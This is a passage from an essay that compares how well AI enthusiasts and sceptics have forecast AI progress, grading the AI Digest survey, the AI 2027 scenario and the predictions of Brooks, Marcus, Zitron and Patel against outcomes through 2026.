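The revenue forecast was the biggest surprise, because people with grand views of AI expected about half of what AI companies earned. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave an out-of-date starting figure instead of the correct one, about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion, while revenue grew almost fivefold.

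By contrast, the respondents overestimated how much public concern about technology would grow. They expected the share of Americans who considered technology the country's main problem to rise at least fourfold, but it rose by about half. This was the only question in the table on which a forecast of no change would have been more accurate than theirs. Some of those who gave the highest numbers had expected job losses and worries about AI safety to capture the public's attention.

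The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. Respondents gave a 60% chance of an increase for hacking, 65% for acting autonomously, and 30% for helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The three forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% each time. Most of the error came from the weapons forecast, where these supposedly alarmist forecasters gave too low a chance of an increase.

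Three questions are too few to judge anyone by, and the survey has other limits. AI Digest recruited volunteers through X and its own newsletter. The table shows a large group's median forecast, which is usually more accurate than a typical member's, as the tournament also found, so a single worried person may have done much worse. The organisers chose questions that matter to people who expect AI to speed up its own development, and such people have probably studied those benchmarks more than anyone else.

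Above all, no group of sceptics answered the same questions. Epoch AI compared people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with those who expected it later, who did very slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Since 90% of respondents expected such AI by 2040, this compared people with grand views to people with slightly less grand ones. The survey shows that people can believe in catastrophe and still forecast AI's abilities well, but it doesn't show whether sceptics would have done better or worse.

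### Grading AI 2027

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. It is one of the grandest forecasts, and it contains unusually many claims that critics can check.

#### Detail and probability

*AI 2027* has the same weakness as Yudkowsky and Soares's story about a virus, since each added detail can only lower its probability or leave it unchanged. This is the conjunction rule. For two events A and B,

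P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A)

and the second factor can't be more than 1. Suppose a story has ten details, and each has an 80% chance of coming true if the earlier ones have. The chance that all ten come true is 0.8 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 11%. A reader who finds each step believable can easily come away thinking the whole story is likely.

Open-minded people may be especially prone to this mistake. Tetlock had experts work through alternative scenarios before forecasting, to try to make them less rigid. According to Overcoming Bias, hedgehogs dismissed the scenarios that didn't fit their theories, and their scores stayed the same. Foxes took the scenarios seriously, and their scores got worse because they gave too much weight to unlikely possibilities.

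Detail also makes a forecast easier to test, because nobody can say when a vague forecast such as "AI will soon change everything" has failed. In the ten-step story, you would expect about eight details to come true and about two to fail, so one wrong detail is little reason to reject the whole story. If only three come true, its author probably misunderstands the subject, and readers can find this out early.

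The details that help test a forecaster's view are those that people with other views would have bet against. Part of *AI 2027* described how companies train their models, but this was already true when it came out, and its authors admit that "this was an easy one". A sceptic would have predicted the same, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the correct description favours neither view.

A blogger's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) uses a format that avoids some of these problems. For each of five subjects, it names one task the author thinks AI has an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year, and a harder one the author thinks it has a 20% chance of doing. If the author is well calibrated, AI should do about four of the easier tasks and about one of the harder ones.

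#### The scores so far

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own forecasts in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. For each numerical prediction, it estimated how fast events were moving compared with the AI 2027 scenario. At a pace of 50%, something predicted to take one year would take two. The overall pace was about 65%, and most of the predictions without numbers were on time.

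The errors varied by subject. In the story, the best SWE-bench Verified score rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. The leading American company was three to nine months ahead of its rivals in the story, but the real gap looked more like zero to two months.

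The 65% depends on how the group combined its results. A plain average of the individual predictions gives 75%, and their median gives 84%. To its credit, the group chose the method that made its forecast look worse. It did so because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which it thought less informative than AI's abilities.

Another result shows how hard it is to score a forecast fairly. Progress in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete ran at 1.04 times the pace of a typical path from the group's forecasting model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the group's published curve, which contained an error. A supporter could cite the first number and a critic the second, though readers in April 2025 had only the published curve to go by.

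The group graded the story again in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). It found that events were now moving at 70–90% of the story's pace, and used 75% as its working figure. The rise from 65% doesn't prove that AI progress had sped up, because the new calculation left out some of the old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had been among the worst misses.

Public attention to AI was the group's biggest numerical error, as it had been for the AI Digest respondents. The group suspects that it chose a poor measure, since AI seemed much more prominent than a year before. That may be true, but people tend to find fault with a measure after it shows they were wrong. The group also judged the mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", to be more of a miss. In it, the Chinese government brings its AI projects together and makes computing power a priority, and the group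 saw no sign of this.

The story was faster than some of its authors expected, so progress at 75% of its pace doesn't make their own forecasts wrong by the same amount. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, thought in 2025 that AI would most likely match the best human programmers around 2030. Their forecasting model's date was December 2028, and the story's was March 2027. People who quote the story as a prediction for 2027 are therefore testing something that Lifland thought probably wouldn't happen.

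The August update makes future scoring harder because the group now forecasts what will happen if AI development goes as fast as is technically possible. If governments slow it down and superintelligence doesn't arrive, the forecast can't be marked wrong. The group thinks this version is more informative, and it may be, but readers will need to watch whether government policy gets blamed when progress was slower than forecast for other reasons.

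Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the group, was struck that three methods of predicting when coding would be fully automated gave nearly the same date, and he became more confident. One method used the length of tasks AI can do, another used how much AI speeds up programmers, and the third used company revenue. But he had supplied important estimates for each method, and the authors concede in a footnote that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

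### The sceptics' dated predictions

Sceptics have made fewer detailed forecasts, but some have put dates on theirs. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has the longest record. On 1 January 2018 he published predictions about cars, robots and space travel, and he has scored them every year since. He did so ahead of time in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026).

Brooks, whose pessimism offended some people in 2018, deserves some credit for being right about much that enthusiasts got wrong. He said that electric cars wouldn't reach 30% of US sales before 2027, and in 2025 they were below 8.5%. He also said that before 2028 no robot would help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, and nobody has yet shown one that reliably helps with even one of them.

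Most of these predictions say that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year, which makes them easy to get right. Brooks's prediction about electric cars would count as correct whether they reached 30% of sales in 2028 or 2128. He says that some of his dates now look wildly optimistic, but he still marks them as correct. An enthusiast's equivalent would be to predict that something will happen "by 2100", which would earn little credit if it came true.

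His prediction about driverless taxis has gone worse. He said that before 2032, no service in a major US city would let passengers choose where to get in and out, even within a limited area. Waymo was running such services in five major cities in 2025. Brooks leaves the prediction open, arguing that the cars aren't truly driverless because people at Waymo can send them instructions remotely. He has a point about the technology, but a forecaster can avoid most errors by choosing the definition after seeing the result. For a different prediction, that such taxis wouldn't reach 50 cities before 2028, he agrees to count Waymo's cars because he expects to be right even so.

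The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes predictions each year. His *25 AI Predictions for 2025* (Marcus, 2025) forecast that artificial general intelligence would not arrive that year and that no system would do more than four of ten hard tasks he had set. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he counts 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions as correct.

That is a good score if Marcus marked his own predictions fairly. But the score is less informative than it looks, because many of his opponents would have predicted the same things. Suppose Marcus gave a 99% chance that general intelligence wouldn't arrive in 2025, and a typical AI Digest respondent gave 95%. When it didn't arrive, the likelihood ratio in his favour was 1.04. Other predictions used words that people can interpret differently, such as "modest" for profits and "very little" for regulation. He also didn't say whether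 "high confidence" meant 80% or 99%, so nobody can check his calibration.

Marcus does much better against bolder opponents. In April 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025, and it wasn't. Marcus (2026) notes in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that Musk has since given the end of 2027 as the date for superhuman ability at everything digital. Marcus says he offered to bet a million dollars against both forecasts and got no reply.

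His account of where the technology was heading has held up less well. When he graded his 2025 list, he wrote that many people would agree AI had reached diminishing returns from scaling (training larger models on more data). Within a year, an AI had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous open questions in mathematics.

The writer Ed Zitron made riskier claims. In November 2024 he called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that big technology firms no longer knew how to grow. Luu checked these claims against the companies' accounts in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* Meta's revenue rose by 22% in 2025, to $201 billion, and by 30% in the first half of 2026. Revenue at Alphabet, Google's parent company, rose by 15% and then 23% over the same periods. Luu has criticized the other side too, finding in an earlier review that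 futurists such as Ray Kurzweil were generally wrong in both their reasoning and their results.

Zitron made the kind of error Tetlock would expect of a hedgehog. He used one idea, that AI is a desperate attempt to hide decline, to explain everything the companies did, and he kept it through several years of rising profits.

#### A sceptic who changed his mind

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel was a more moderate sceptic. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he said he now expects AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

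AI's progress in mathematics persuaded Patel. In 2024 AI could barely solve any problems in a high school competition, and by autumn 2026 it had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI is best at, because researchers can test whether an idea improves a model without needing a new theory to explain why. He also cites evidence from inside AI companies, including Anthropic's statement that its Claude models lead more than 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% six months earlier.

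For about a year and a half, Patel had argued that AI's inability to learn on the job makes it less useful than its test scores suggest. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he keeps that argument and still says it is "totally wrong" to think a system like GPT-6 could automate all office work. But he now thinks AI can speed up AI research without learning on the job, and that faster research will supply whatever AI still lacks.

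He behaved as a fox should, changing only the part of his view that had failed. His surprise is also evidence that moderate sceptics underestimated AI in 2026. It is much weaker evidence for his new dates, which nobody can score yet. A forecaster who has just been surprised can overreact, and his new view isn't wholly independent of the people he used to disagree with, since Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, helped him research and write the essay.

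### Which errors go with which view

People with grand views most often go wrong by expecting things too soon. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists a 1958 forecast by Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took 39 years. In 1970 Marvin Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. The archive collects only failures, so it can't show how often such forecasts fail. But the chess example shows that a forecast can be far too early and still describe something that eventually happens.

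They also tend to assume that the world will react as quickly as the technology improves. The AI Digest respondents and the AI Futures Project both overestimated public concern, and the AI Futures Project also expected a Chinese response that hadn't come. Adoption can also fall short of their expectations. Industry leaders had promised digital workers for 2025, but Newport, in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, describes ChatGPT Agent spending fourteen minutes failing to choose an item from a menu on a property website.

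Revenue is an exception. In 2025 customers paid AI companies far more than even the enthusiasts in the survey expected. But other grand forecasts were too high. *Situational Awareness, a two-year scorecard* (2026) found that in the spring of 2026 AI revenue was still well behind the $100 billion a year sketched in a well-known 2024 essay. The evidence is too mixed to say that grand views push revenue forecasts up or down.

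People with modest views have mostly gone wrong by underestimating how well AI can do tasks on a computer, especially where a machine can check the answer. The superforecasters did this in 2022 and Patel in 2026. Some sceptics have also claimed that a method will never work, which is a much bolder forecast than it sounds. Marcus told Newport that language models would never be able to do what the makers of agents had promised. For many products, it has been safe to predict that they wouldn't work within the year, but that doesn't support the claim that they never will.

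Modest forecasters have done best on machines that have to work in homes and on streets, where progress depends on factories, laws and physical obstacles as well as software. Both records fit the general finding Tetlock describes in the Wharton interview, that people expect too much change in the short term and too little in the long term.

This pattern gives little reason to lower a benchmark score predicted by someone with a grand view, but it makes sense to expect public alarm or a political response later than that person predicts. Sceptics deserve more trust when they say that robots won't be looking after the elderly next year than when they say AI won't be able to solve some well-defined problem. These records don't justify raising or lowering someone's estimate of the risk of catastrophe merely because their views are generally grand or modest.

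The next few years will provide a better test, because people on both sides have now answered some of the same questions. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo gives a chance of more than 50% that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. The researcher Ege Erdil, who expects full automation around 2040, gives it about 20%. If it happens, Kokotajlo will have assigned the outcome at least 2.5 times the probability Erdil did, and if it doesn't, the ratio will be at least 1.6 in Erdil's favour.

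Erdil's forecasts for 2027 also show how far the modest position has moved. He expects AI that can beat any video game sold on the online store Steam, and robots that can fold laundry at roughly human speed. Brooks says that dexterous robot hands won't be generally available before 2030. Both could be right if the laundry-folding robots exist only in laboratories. But if no robot can fold laundry at about that speed by the end of 2027, Brooks, the older of the two sceptics, will have forecast this better than Erdil.
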